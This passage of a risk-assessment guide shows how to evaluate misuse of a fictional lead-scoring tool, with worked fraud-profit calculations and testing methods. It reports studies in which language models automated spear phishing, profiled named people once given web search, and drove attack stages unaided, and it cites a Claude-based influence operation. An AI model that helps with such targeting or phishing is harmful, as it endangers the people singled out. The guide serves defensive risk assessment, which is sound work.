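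### Taking an inventory of the tool

The inventory records what customers can do with the tool. An assessor should fill it in by opening an ordinary customer account and trying each setting, since sales material describes the uses the provider hopes for. The table below is the inventory for the fictional lead-scoring company used in the earlier calculations.

| Item | What to record | The example service |
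|---|---|---|
| People covered | Whose records the tool holds or can obtain | Business contacts and consumers on lists that customers upload |
| Fields | Traits that customers supply and traits that the provider adds | Job, location and past replies from the customer; age band and estimated income from a data broker |
| Labels | Who chooses the outcome to predict, and from what options | The customer, using any column of yes-or-no values |
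| Form of output | Scores, ranks, explanations or finished lists | A score from 0 to 100, with the three traits that raised it most |
| Export routes | How scores leave the service | File download and an automatic feed |
| Connected tools | What software can act on the scores | The customer's CRM system, an email sender and a telephone dialler |

Some misuses become apparent only when the assessor reads entries together. Age band is a common marketing field and a free choice of label is a selling point, but together they let a customer rank older people by any behaviour the customer has recorded. The explanations help sales staff understand a score, but they would also show a fraudster which traits predict a reply.

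The row on people covered should also record whether one customer's data improves another customer's scores, as it did at Epsilon and KBM. If the example service fits a separate model for each customer, a fraudster's records stay in the fraudster's account. If it pools customers' records, its 20 malicious customers can affect the scores that the other 19,980 receive, and the honest customers' records can help the fraudsters.

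Export routes and connected tools determine how much the provider can learn later about how customers use the tool's output. When a customer sends email through a connected service, the provider may be able to see the volume, the complaints and perhaps the text. If the customer downloads a file instead, the provider sees nothing after the download. An assessor should record what evidence each route leaves with the provider, because the later work on monitoring depends on it.

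### Writing misuse cases by substitution

An assessor can start with an ordinary use and change the population, the label and the action taken on the ranked list, since these three factors determine whether the ranking does harm. For example, a theatre might upload its past ticket buyers, score them by how likely they are to renew a subscription, and phone the top 500 with an offer.

- **Change the population.** The theatre's customers become people who were recently widowed, or the members of a religious minority.
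- **Change the label.** "Renewed a subscription" becomes "sent money to a stranger" or "signed a petition against the government".
- **Change the action.** The phone call offers a subscription to a theatre that doesn't exist.

A single change may be enough. The false theatre needs only a new action, and nothing inside the scoring service would look different. More often a serious misuse case combines several changes, as in these two for the example service:

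| | Prize fraud | Search for protesters |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A mail fraudster with a registered company | A contractor working for a security service |
| Population | Older people who answer charity appeals | Members of civic groups and their contacts |
| Label | Paid a fee after an earlier prize letter | Attended a demonstration |
| Action | Post another prize letter | Question, watch or detain the highest scorers |
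| Step the tool helps with | Choosing whom to write to | Choosing whom to investigate |
| Steps it does not help with | Printing, postage, collecting payments | Gathering names, finding people, making arrests |
| Harm | Many losses, some of them repeated | Loss of liberty, and fear among people never detained |
| What the provider might notice | Age and donation fields, a vague company description | Fields on group membership, a label unrelated to sales |

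The layout follows the "threat profile" in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST. A threat profile names the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the model's relevance to each task, and the harm. Going through the chain guards against exaggeration, because it shows that in both cases the tool helps the attacker with only one step.

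A poor model protects fraud victims, because the fraudster wastes postage on people who don't answer, but when a security service uses one, more innocent people come under suspicion. An assessor would therefore be wrong to dismiss the search for protesters because the scores were unreliable.

The actor in a misuse case need not be a criminal. Sky Betting and Gaming applied an ordinary label and an ordinary action to its own customers, and its models could still direct marketing at people who could not stop gambling. To catch cases like this, the assessor should include the honest theatre among the possible actors and ask who would be worse off if the tool worked as advertised.

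### Other methods for building the list

Misuse cases come from software engineering, where designers describe what a system should do in short stories called use cases. A misuse case (some engineers call it an abuse case) is the same kind of story with a hostile user. Misuse cases are useful because sales staff, lawyers and programmers can all read them and object to them, but a list of them covers only the misuses someone thought to write down.

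An attack tree works backwards from the attacker's goal. The assessor writes the goal at the top, then the ways of reaching it, then what each way requires. For the prize fraud, the goal might be a list of people likely to pay. A fraudster could buy the list from a broker, reuse the names of past victims, or score a general mailing list with the example service. The tree shows that blocking one of these routes leaves the others open, which is a first step towards estimating marginal risk, the harm a tool adds beyond the alternatives. Trees grow quickly, so they are best kept for the few outcomes that matter most.

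LINDDUN, a method for finding privacy threats, starts with the data. The assessor diagrams how personal data moves through the system and checks each point for several kinds of threat, such as linking records about the same person or disclosing them to someone else. For the example service, this would draw attention to the age and income fields from the data broker and to any pooling of customers' records. The method is less useful for a fraudster who uploads a list, receives scores and posts letters, since much of the harm happens after the data has left the system.

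The AI Safety Institute's guidance is the most explicit about record-keeping. The Institute asks developers to document how they chose their threat profiles, why they judged the coverage adequate and how they will update the list. It also recommends gathering evidence from comparable systems already in use, which for a lead-scoring service would include the court records on Epsilon and KBM. According to NIST, the Institute revised its July 2024 draft after comments from more than 70 experts and issued the second draft in January 2025.

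The guidance is voluntary and covers large general-purpose models. According to a footnote, people can also misuse "smaller, domain-specific models", but these are out of scope. A lead-scoring provider can still use the procedure, but it can't claim that the Institute designed it for such tools. A small company probably needs only the substitutions and an attack tree for each of the most serious outcomes, plus LINDDUN if it buys or pools personal data.

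### Deciding when to stop

Any general tool can be misused in more ways than anyone can study. If the assessor of the example service lists 6 populations, 5 labels and 8 actions, there are 240 combinations to review. At an hour each, that would take six 40-hour weeks, and one more population would add 40 combinations. The AI Safety Institute lists the same difficulty for general-purpose models, which users apply in areas the developer never considered. The Council of the European Union likewise says an exhaustive list of uncontrolled surveillance products is impossible by definition.

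A workable stopping rule tests each combination for severity, plausibility and whether the provider can act.

To judge how severe a misuse would be, an assessor can use the AI Act's criteria, which the European Commission must consider before adding a use to the high-risk list. They include how intense the harm is, how many people it affects, whether those people are in a vulnerable position, whether they can opt out, and how reversible the outcome is. The number of people matters as much as the loss to each. An average loss of $109 is small for one person, but one Epsilon client had more than 218,000 victims.

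**Plausibility.** The assessor has to name a kind of actor who would want the result and a step that the tool makes easier. Carter Musheno, in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm. Ranking companies as ransom targets does poorly on this test if the attackers, like the suspected ShinyHunters member, break in wherever they find exposed keys, because their constraint is access. The assessor should reconsider this misuse if a gang has more break-ins than it can follow up and needs to choose among them.

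A documented precedent makes a misuse case plausible, but the lack of one should not rule it out, because a customer who downloads a ranked list leaves little evidence.

**Whether the provider can act.** The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage only the risks they can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. This limit keeps the work finite but is too narrow for scoring tools, because checking customers and monitoring their accounts may do more against fraud than any change to the model. The provider can also withdraw a feature or decline to sell it.

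This last test should therefore determine where a case goes next, and should never delete a severe and plausible case. If a control exists, the case goes to the detailed assessment. If none exists, it goes to whoever decides whether to sell the product at all. Deleting cases that have no control would remove the risks the provider is least able to handle.

The assessor can then merge cases that need the same control. A fake prize, a fake charity and a fake theatre all depend on a customer with a dishonest business, so one entry can cover them. The assessor stops when a new random batch of combinations adds no new entry.

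The batch size determines how much a random review proves. Suppose the assessor draws 60 of the 240 combinations at random and finds nothing new. If 10 of the 240 would have revealed something new, the draw would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. If only 3 would have, it would miss them all about 42% of the time. Random review is good at showing that no common type of misuse is missing, but it can easily miss a rare one. For rare and grave outcomes, the assessor should search deliberately by building an attack tree from each outcome back to the tool.

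The main objection to such rules is that they miss new combinations. The draw covers only combinations that somebody wrote down, and each part may pass the tests alone. A lead score, a program that writes personal letters and a program that places calls are all ordinary, but a customer who connects them could find, contact and persuade fraud victims with hardly any staff. The harm in the dating network built with Claude also came from the combination.

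The AI Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other systems, and the Council asks exporters to consider whether a product could become part of a harmful system, but neither gives a method for finding the combinations that matter. A partial answer is to revisit the list of misuses whenever the inventory changes or a relevant case becomes public. For the example service, each new data source, export route or connected tool would require a new round of substitutions. This works for connections the provider builds, but when a customer downloads the scores and joins them to other software, the inventory stays the same and nothing prompts a review.

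## Estimating how much the tool would help an attacker

The assessor has to estimate how much easier the tool would make the step named in each misuse case, because a ranking that a fraudster could get from a spreadsheet adds little to the danger. For crimes committed for money, the estimate can start from the attacker's profit.

### When it pays to attack someone

A fraudster who phones a thousand people pays for a thousand calls, and most of them lead nowhere. Cormac Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treated this as a classification problem, in which the fraudster tries to separate people who would pay from people who would not. His model has six quantities:

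- *N* is the number of people the fraudster could contact.
- *d* is the share of them who would fall victim if contacted (the base rate).
- *G* is the net gain from each victim.
- *C* is the cost of each attempt that fails.
- *t* is the share of potential victims whom the fraudster contacts (recall).
- *f* is the share of everyone else whom the fraudster contacts (the false-positive rate).

The expected profit is the gain from victims minus the money wasted on everyone else:

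$$\text{profit} = N\,[\,d \cdot t \cdot G - (1-d) \cdot f \cdot C\,]$$

*G* is net of the cost of a successful attempt, so if a call costs $20 and the victim sends $2,020, *G* is $2,000. A campaign makes money only when its precision, the share of contacted people who fall victim, is higher than *C*/(*G* + *C*).

Suppose a fraudster could contact a million people, of whom 0.5% would fall victim. Each victim brings in $2,000 and each failed attempt costs $20, so the break-even precision, the share of people contacted who must fall victim to cover the costs, is 20/2,020, or just under 1%. A scoring tool places half of the potential victims in the top tenth of its ranking, a lift of 5, which is close to the 4.4 that Zhang's model achieved for a carmaker.

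| Group contacted | People | Victims | Precision | Gain | Wasted on failures | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% | $10.0m | $19.9m | −$9.9m |
| Top tenth | 100,000 | 2,500 | 2.5% | $5.0m | $1.95m | $3.05m |
| The other nine tenths | 900,000 | 2,500 | 0.28% | $5.0m | $17.95m | −$12.95m |

The fraud earns $3.05 million with scores but loses $9.9 million without them, so nobody would run it for long without scores. The 2,500 potential victims in the lower nine tenths escape because finding them would cost more than they would pay.

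The top tenth is an arbitrary cutoff. A fraudster who can see the whole ranking makes the most money by working down it until the next person's chance of paying falls to the break-even figure. The best possible profit is therefore at least $3.05 million and probably somewhat more.

### Cheap attacks, costly attacks and small budgets

If software makes the contact and a failed attempt costs only $1, the fraudster would earn about $9.0 million by contacting everyone, compared with $4.9 million by contacting only the top tenth of the list. The break-even precision is now 0.05%, and the precision among the lower nine tenths is well above that.

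| Cost of a failed attempt | Profit from everyone | Profit from the top tenth | Added by selecting the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $9.0m | $4.9m | Nothing |
| $10 | $0.05m | $4.03m | $3.98m |
| $20 | −$9.9m | $3.05m | $3.05m |
| $50 | −$39.75m | $0.13m | $0.13m |

In the last two rows, a fraudster without scores would give up, so the baseline profit is zero. Scoring helps most when the cost per contact is near the point where contacting everyone stops being profitable, about $10 in this example. At $50 per contact, the fraudster needs a narrower selection. If the top 1% of the ranking held a tenth of the victims, contacting only those 10,000 people would yield a profit of $525,000.

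When contact is cheap, as in the first row, the scoring tool adds little because the fraud is already very profitable without it. But cheap contact also doubles the number of victims from 2,500 to 5,000, so an assessor would be wrong to read the tool's small effect as good news.

Most frauds take considerable money or work at some stage. Herley points out that emails offering a share of a Nigerian fortune cost almost nothing to send, but every reply starts a long and laborious correspondence, so the scammer wants replies only from people who will go on to pay. He argues that scammers mention Nigeria because the story is so notorious that most people delete the email at once. Likely victims select themselves by replying, so the email already does the job of a scoring tool at no extra cost. A lead score would help with this kind of fraud only if it identified likely victims better than the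 email does.

A post on the security blog flyingpenguin, also titled *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, disputes this picture of the victims. It cites a linguistic analysis of the emails by Ottenheimer, who said that the victims were mainly well-educated westerners such as professors, doctors and bankers. If so, the email may select for something other than gullibility. The profit equation is unaffected, because it requires only that some people pay and that something observable sets them apart.

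A ranking also makes a small attacker less likely to run out of money before finding a victim. A fraudster with $4,000 can afford 200 attempts at $20 each. The chance that all 200 fail is about 37% if the fraudster picks people at random from the example population, but about 0.6% if they pick from the top tenth of the ranking. Scoring could therefore let people with little money attempt a fraud that previously only a larger operation could sustain.

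### Why rare victims are hard to find

As potential victims become rarer, the number of actual victims falls even faster. In one of Herley's examples, a successful attack gains nine times what a failed one costs. The most profitable strategy then reaches 81.8% of potential victims when they make up 10% of people, but only 34.0% when they make up 1%. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore cuts the number of actual victims by a factor of 24.

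Herley's later article *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* gives a quick test of how good a ranking has to be. If one person in 10,000 would fall victim and the attacker needs to succeed once in every 20 attempts, the attacker must find traits that are about 500 times as common among victims as among others. By comparison, mammograms, after decades of work, produce a positive result about 14.5 times as often in women with breast cancer as in women without it. The best sales model described earlier had a lift of 19 in its top 0.1%. At a base rate of one in 10,000, that lift would give a precision of 0.19%, far below the 5% this attacker needs.

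Herley argues that an attacker would struggle to get the examples needed to train a better model. Telling victims from others with high accuracy might take hundreds of known victims, but finding them would cost too much without an accurate model. He adds that criminals are unlikely to share results with one another, since they compete for the same people.

Fraudsters avoided this problem at Epsilon, KBM and Macromark because each could benefit from victims that others had found. An assessor should therefore give little weight to the rarity of victims if the tool lets customers benefit from each other's data.

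Herley also suggests wasting attackers' effort by planting decoys that look like good prospects but never pay. This works with dummy bank accounts. It would be awkward for a scoring service, because false names would also waste its honest customers' money.

### Marginal risk and the choice of comparison

To estimate marginal risk, the assessor needs to know how much an attacker could profit with the tool and how much the same attacker could profit with the alternatives already available.

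The idea entered AI policy through a debate about open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) objected that warnings about these models often didn't compare them with existing alternatives. For instance, a language model may give accurate information about dangerous viruses, but so may a web search. An earlier policy brief had urged people to compare open models with closed ones or with older technology, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia.

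Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for an assessment. The right-hand column below applies them to a prize fraudster who uses the fictional lead-scoring service.

| Step | Prize fraud with the example service |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A mail fraudster uses scores to choose whom to write to |
| Describe the existing risk | Fraudsters already buy mailing lists and reuse victims' names |
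| Describe the existing defences | Prosecutors charge fraudsters and brokers, and banks question some payments |
| Find evidence of marginal risk | Count the extra victims compared with the fraudster's next best list |
| Judge how easily new defences could reduce it | The provider could check customers or withhold some data |
| State the uncertainties and assumptions | Nobody knows the fraudster's response rates or how easily they could switch supplier |

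Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own preliminary analyses, the risk added by open models depended on the type of misuse. They judged the added risk low for finding software flaws, because attackers had automated tools to do so long before open models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models let people with no photo-editing skill produce them.

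Marginal risk is now a common standard. The U.S. AI Safety Institute limits its misuse guidance to the additional or novel risk a model introduces. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks as most useful where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without a language model, mainly from historical frequencies and case studies, and then estimates how much the model adds.

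The estimate for a scoring tool can change greatly depending on what the tool is compared with. In the running example, suppose a fraudster who sorts a list by recency in a spreadsheet would find 20% of potential victims in the top tenth. At $20 per failure, the fraud would earn $20,000, so the scoring tool would add almost all of its $3.05 million. Now suppose the same fraudster could buy 100,000 names from a broker, and that this list contained 45% of the potential victims. At the $65 per 1,000 names that KBM's smaller clients might have paid, the list would cost $6,500 and the fraud would earn about $2.54 million. The scoring tool would then add only about $0.51 million.

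An assessor should compare the tool with the best alternative that the attacker in the misuse case could get. A professional mail fraudster may know several brokers, while a newcomer may know none and may lack the skill to use free software. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their framework doesn't cover unknown kinds of misuse, and that it can't be used to decide whether to release a model because it doesn't compare benefits with risks.

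### Separating the data from the algorithm

A scoring service may give an attacker two things they lack: information about people and a way to rank them. These call for different controls, so the assessor should estimate separately how much each would help. The table below gives the fraudster's profit from the top tenth of the ranking under invented but plausible assumptions. The percentages are the shares of potential victims who fall in that tenth.

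| Ranking method | Fraudster's own data | With the provider's added data |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting in a spreadsheet | $0.02m (20%) | $2.04m (40%) |
| Free modelling software | $0.83m (28%) | $2.85m (48%) |
| The provider's model | $1.03m (30%) | $3.05m (50%) |

The provider's model adds only $0.2 million over free software, though it adds more over the spreadsheet. The added data is worth $2.02 million in every row. A fraudster with free software would therefore lose very little if the provider withdrew its model but let customers download the data. Withdrawing the data while keeping the model would cut the fraudster's profit by two thirds.

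A provider can fill in such a table for a legitimate outcome, such as whether someone answers a charity's letter. It runs the same records through its own model and a free one, then repeats both runs without the data fields it supplies. The contributions of the model and the data may not add up as neatly as they do here, since a better model can get more out of richer data. An uplift trial, which compares people working with and without the tool, can then show whether real users achieve the measured improvement.

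Real cases also suggest that data often matters more than the algorithm. A standard model achieved most of the gain in the electric-car study, and Macromark's lists of past victims needed no model. A service can also let people use its data without giving them a list. Ford describes a US political committee that promised donors a chance to win dinner with Donald Trump in 2016. Instead of building a donor list or buying an expensive one, it spent $108,000 on Facebook ads in three weeks, relying on Facebook's predictions of who supported Trump. It raised more than $1.1 million that year and spent $31,000 supporting the campaign. Ford notes that the committee may not have broken any law.

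The age bands and incomes that the example service buys from a data broker deserve more attention than the quality of its model. A provider that supplies no data and only fits a standard model to what customers upload usually adds little risk from skilled attackers, but it adds more from people who couldn't have fitted a model alone.

### Speed and scale

Profit per campaign leaves out how fast an attacker can work and how many campaigns one person can run. In a piece published by CSIS, Musheno says an evaluation should measure changes in speed, scale, reliability, concealment and the expertise required. It should also measure the resources the attacker already has and the work people would still have to do.

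The time a tool saves, like the profit it adds, depends on what the attacker would otherwise use. One person who spent a minute on each of a million records would need about eight working years. A scoring tool takes minutes, but if the records are already in columns, a spreadsheet can sort them in seconds, so the tool saves little time. Someone has to read raw text, such as social media posts, before sorting it, so a language model that extracts the relevant traits can save most of those eight years.

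Anthropic has tried to score this kind of help for cyberattacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned over a year. It gives each account a score from 0 to 100 based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

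Technical skill and the number of attack techniques were weak predictors of risk, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.27. Dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many techniques as the most dangerous user, who stood out by building software that let the AI move from one stage of an attack to the next without human involvement. The equivalent at a scoring service would be a customer who connects the scores to an email sender and a dialler. An assessor who measured only the quality of the ranking would miss most of the help this customer gets.

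Guru and colleagues add the three components of their score, although risk formulas usually multiply their components. With multiplication, a user who has built working malware but has no known victims would score zero. Addition gives such a user a score above zero, but the total no longer predicts harm. An assessor could use the total to decide which misuse cases to examine first, and should then estimate the damage with something like Herley's equation.

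### Harms that need only one victim

A stalker wants to find one particular person, so profit is the wrong measure of how much the tool would help. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* covers only attackers who want money, and doesn't establish which people are most at risk from other attackers. Fraudsters have to pay for every failed attempt, so people are safer from them when suitable targets are rare. Rarity protects people much less from an attacker who needs only one correct identification.

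Suppose an official wants to know which of 10,000 employees wrote an anonymous complaint. Checking them in random order would take about 5,000 checks on average. If a tool ranks the writer among its top 20, the official needs at most 20 checks. Only one of those 20 people wrote the complaint, so the precision is 5%, but the official can interview them all in a week. The useful measure here is the chance that the right person appears on a list short enough to check by hand.

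When a security service persecutes dissidents, its mistakes mostly harm the people it wrongly arrests. If it values catching one dissident 50 times as much as it minds arresting the wrong person, it would accept up to 50 wrongful arrests for each dissident caught, which is a break-even precision of 1/51, or just under 2%. A more accurate tool could spare some of those 50 people while exposing more dissidents, so an assessor can't treat higher accuracy as a safety improvement.

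Blackmailers want money, but they may need only one wealthy victim with a damaging secret. If a service joins a customer's list to data about debts or health, the blackmailer may find the secret in a single row and have no use for the ranking. The service's marginal contribution then comes entirely from the data, and its size depends on whether the blackmailer could have found the same fact elsewhere.

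The assessment should list these harms separately, with the severity for each person and the chance that the tool would identify that person. If the assessor averages the harm over a million contacts, one person's imprisonment or murder will barely change the average.

### Whether marginal reasoning excuses every supplier

A supplier can always argue that an attacker it turned away would go elsewhere. If every supplier argues this, each can report a marginal risk near zero while together they supply every attacker. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this complaint about AI developers. It compares them to a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses with poor security and has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. That chance would not be acceptable just because other careless laboratories exist.

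Judging each supplier's controls separately can miss most of what suppliers could achieve together. Suppose three list suppliers each have an independent 90% chance of accepting a given fraudster. The fraudster then has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one that accepts. If one supplier starts refusing all fraudsters, that chance falls only to 99%, so the supplier can correctly say its own controls hardly matter. But if all three reduce their acceptance rate to 20%, the chance falls to about 49%.

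AI companies have written this kind of comparison into their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework at that time let the company relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The company also had to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score because the company allowed comparisons with competitors to justify releases.

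Williams and colleagues reply that adding another supplier makes no difference only if the attacker knows about the alternative, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing extra from using both products together. An assessor can check these conditions, and they often fail for scoring tools. A fraudster may not know which brokers ask few questions, and moving data to a new service takes work. One supplier's list of past victims may also be more useful when another supplier's model uses it to find similar people.

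Courts don't always accept the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have changed nothing, but some courts would hold all five liable. Prosecutors charged Epsilon, KBM and Macromark, although each could have pointed to the other two as alternative suppliers.

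Comparing a tool with its latest rival is also a problem because the baseline changes with each release. Alaga and Chen, in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, found that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with the world before modern AI or with the riskiest model already available. With the second comparison, each release can look safe while the total risk keeps growing. If every new scoring tool raised a fraudster's takings by 10% over the best existing one, seven releases would almost double them.

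An assessor can avoid this by fixing one baseline, such as the alternatives available in a stated year, and reporting the total harm alongside the marginal figure. The marginal figure still helps in choosing controls, because withdrawing a feature that any fraudster could replace with a spreadsheet would burden honest customers while protecting almost nobody. But a provider that argues a feature is replaceable should have to name the replacement, its price and its likely performance, and show that the attacker could get it. Even then, the argument justifies only leaving the feature in place, not continuing to serve a customer the provider knows to be a fraud.

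## Testing for misuse when no single output is dangerous

An estimate of how much a tool would help an attacker rests partly on guesses, such as the share of victims a ranking would catch. Testing can replace some of these guesses with measurements, but the two usual tests for AI misuse don't provide the measurements needed. A refusal test sends a system harmful requests and counts how many it declines. A dangerous-capability benchmark tests a system on hard tasks in subjects such as hacking or virology, and a high score is a warning sign. A lead-scoring service passes both tests because customers send it tables, not harmful requests, and it can't do the benchmark's tasks.

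### Why the usual tests pass these tools

Unlike a scoring service, a language model can refuse a request, but models rarely do so when a task looks like ordinary research. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, built a tool that used 2024 models to look people up online and write them personalised phishing emails. The models never refused to gather information about a target.

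Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, asked models to profile named people. The models refused most often when they had no web search and could do the least harm. In that condition, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 70% of the requests and Qwen3 Coder 97%, and the few facts that models offered were nearly all wrong. Once the models could search the web and find real information, they stopped refusing.

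Refusal rates also depend on the product built around a model, so a rate measured on one product is weak evidence about another. Gemini 2.5 Pro's "deep research" mode refused every request, while an agent the researchers built on the same model refused about 3%.

Benchmarks fail for a different reason. The ability that enables misuse is also the one customers pay for, so an assessor who set a maximum acceptable lift would pass only the products that work poorly.

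### Testing a whole task

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) showed that models judged safe individually can enable misuse when combined. The assessor should therefore test the chain of tools an attacker would use, including tools from other companies. A whole-task test starts from a misuse case, runs every step, and scores only the final result.

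For prize fraud with the example service, the chain might be scoring a list, exporting the top tenth, writing letters with a language model and sending them. The assessor measures the number of replies per dollar, then repeats the test with the scoring tool replaced, for instance by a spreadsheet sort. The change in replies per dollar shows what the scoring tool contributed.

A tool can greatly improve one step of a task without making people more likely to complete it. Musheno's piece for CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were no more likely to finish a similar sequence of steps in a laboratory than those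 without it.

Phishing is closer to target selection. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested a full sequence of steps, all of which marketers also carry out, on 7,741 employees of a German university. Software searched the web for each person's email address, and language models turned the results into a short profile and then wrote an email to suit it.

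| Type of email | People | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a language model | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Personalised by software | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 100 | 24.2% |

The researcher's emails drew clicks at more than twice the rate of the software's, but each one took seven minutes to write, while an automated email cost about three cents. If the researcher's time cost $30 an hour, a click would cost about $14 by hand and 30 cents by software. The assessor has to choose the measure that fits the misuse case, because the click rate matters more to someone pursuing a few particular people, while a mass fraudster cares more about the cost per click.

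The experiment also shows that testing one step alone can mislead. People with the longest profiles clicked significantly less often than those with short and medium profiles, who clicked 12.7% and 12.1% of the time. An assessor who examined only the profiles would expect the longest ones to produce the most dangerous emails.

Personalisation probably helped less than the table suggests, because part of the gap in click rates came from differences between the recipients. Most of the generic emails went to people the search had found nothing about, while all the personalised ones went to people with some public information. When the researchers sent generic emails to small samples of people with public information, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked, depending on the sample.

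The university warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the click rates, and exempted the emails from its spam filter, which probably raised them. The test measured only clicks, so it doesn't show how many people would have gone on to give away a password or money.

### Running the same data under two purposes

A paired-purpose test checks whether anything the provider can observe changes when the purpose changes. The assessor opens one account as a charity planning an appeal and another as a fraudster planning a prize letter, then uploads the same invented contacts to both. The assessor then compares the scores, any warnings, and the records the service keeps, such as company descriptions, field names and exports.

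If a harmful account and a harmless one use the same label, their scores will match, but their records may differ. To check whether the difference is large enough to use, the assessor can, for example, prepare 20 such pairs and ask a reviewer to pick the harmful account in each. A reviewer who guesses would get about 10 right and has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more, so one who scores that high has probably found a real clue, which the provider can then identify. A result near 10 suggests that the provider needs information from outside the service, such as who the customer is.

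The harmful accounts have to be convincing. If the assessor writes an obviously crooked company description, the reviewer will spot it, but a real fraudster would take more care. Someone other than the assessor should write these accounts and try to make them look honest.

The assessor can also test a language model with a pair of requests, only one of which states the purpose. A system that reacts only when the user states a criminal purpose offers little protection, since criminals have no reason to state it.

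A detection test by Heiding and colleagues shows why matched pairs matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked to spot suspicious emails, reached 97% accuracy with no false alarms. This is weak evidence against their conclusion that only the sender's intentions separate a good phishing email from a legitimate one, because the test contained 363 phishing emails and only 18 legitimate ones, which came from the researchers' own inboxes. A program that called everything phishing would have been 95% accurate. With so few legitimate emails, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 15%. A paired test would have matched each fake invitation with a real one on the same subject.

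Real users sometimes apply one workflow to two different purposes. Anthropic found that someone in Kenya was using Claude to produce batches of 50 political posts that looked like spontaneous public opinion, and was using the same workflow to promote retail brands.

### Comparing people with and without the tool

An uplift trial assigns volunteers at random to do a task with the tool or without it. For the example service, the task could be to pick 50 people likely to have replied to an old charity mailing, using records with the names removed. The assessor already knows who replied. One group uses the service, and the other uses the best alternative identified in the marginal-risk estimate. A volunteer succeeds if at least a set number of the 50 people did reply.

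Suppose 20% of volunteers succeed without the tool, and the assessor decides that a rise to 35% would matter. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha}\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 0.20 and 0.35, and *p̄* is their average, 0.275. For a 5% significance level, *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.96, which means a tool with no effect would appear to have one in 5% of trials. For 80% power, *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.84, which means the trial would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. The top of the fraction is about 3.10 and the bottom is 0.0225, so each group needs about 138 people.

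| Rise in success to detect | People per group, 5% level | People per group, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | 39 | 66 |
| 20% to 35% | 138 | 235 |
| 20% to 25% | 1,094 | 1,856 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the stricter 0.5% level for new claims of cause and effect, partly because early trials can influence important decisions about releasing AI systems. A small company will struggle to recruit 470 people. It could recruit somewhat fewer by counting the repliers on each list instead of recording only success or failure, since a count preserves more information.

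A smaller trial that finds no effect is weak evidence that there is none. With 50 people per group, a trial has only 39% power to detect a rise from 20% to 35%, so it would miss that rise about six times in ten. Suppose 10 of 50 people succeed without the tool and 13 of 50 succeed with it. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 22. This result would not justify a provider's claim of "no uplift".

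To support a claim of no important uplift, the assessor should decide before the trial how large a rise would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below that threshold. If the tool truly made no difference, a trial with about 112 people per group would have an 80% chance of ruling out a 15-point rise.

Hong and colleagues' biology trial shows how hard this testing can be, even with far more effort than a scoring company could put in. In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete a set of tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models finished the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

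Measures of partial success suggested a modest benefit from AI. The group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and a pooled analysis estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, though that estimate was also compatible with no benefit. When few people are likely to finish a task, the assessor should choose measures of partial success before the trial starts.

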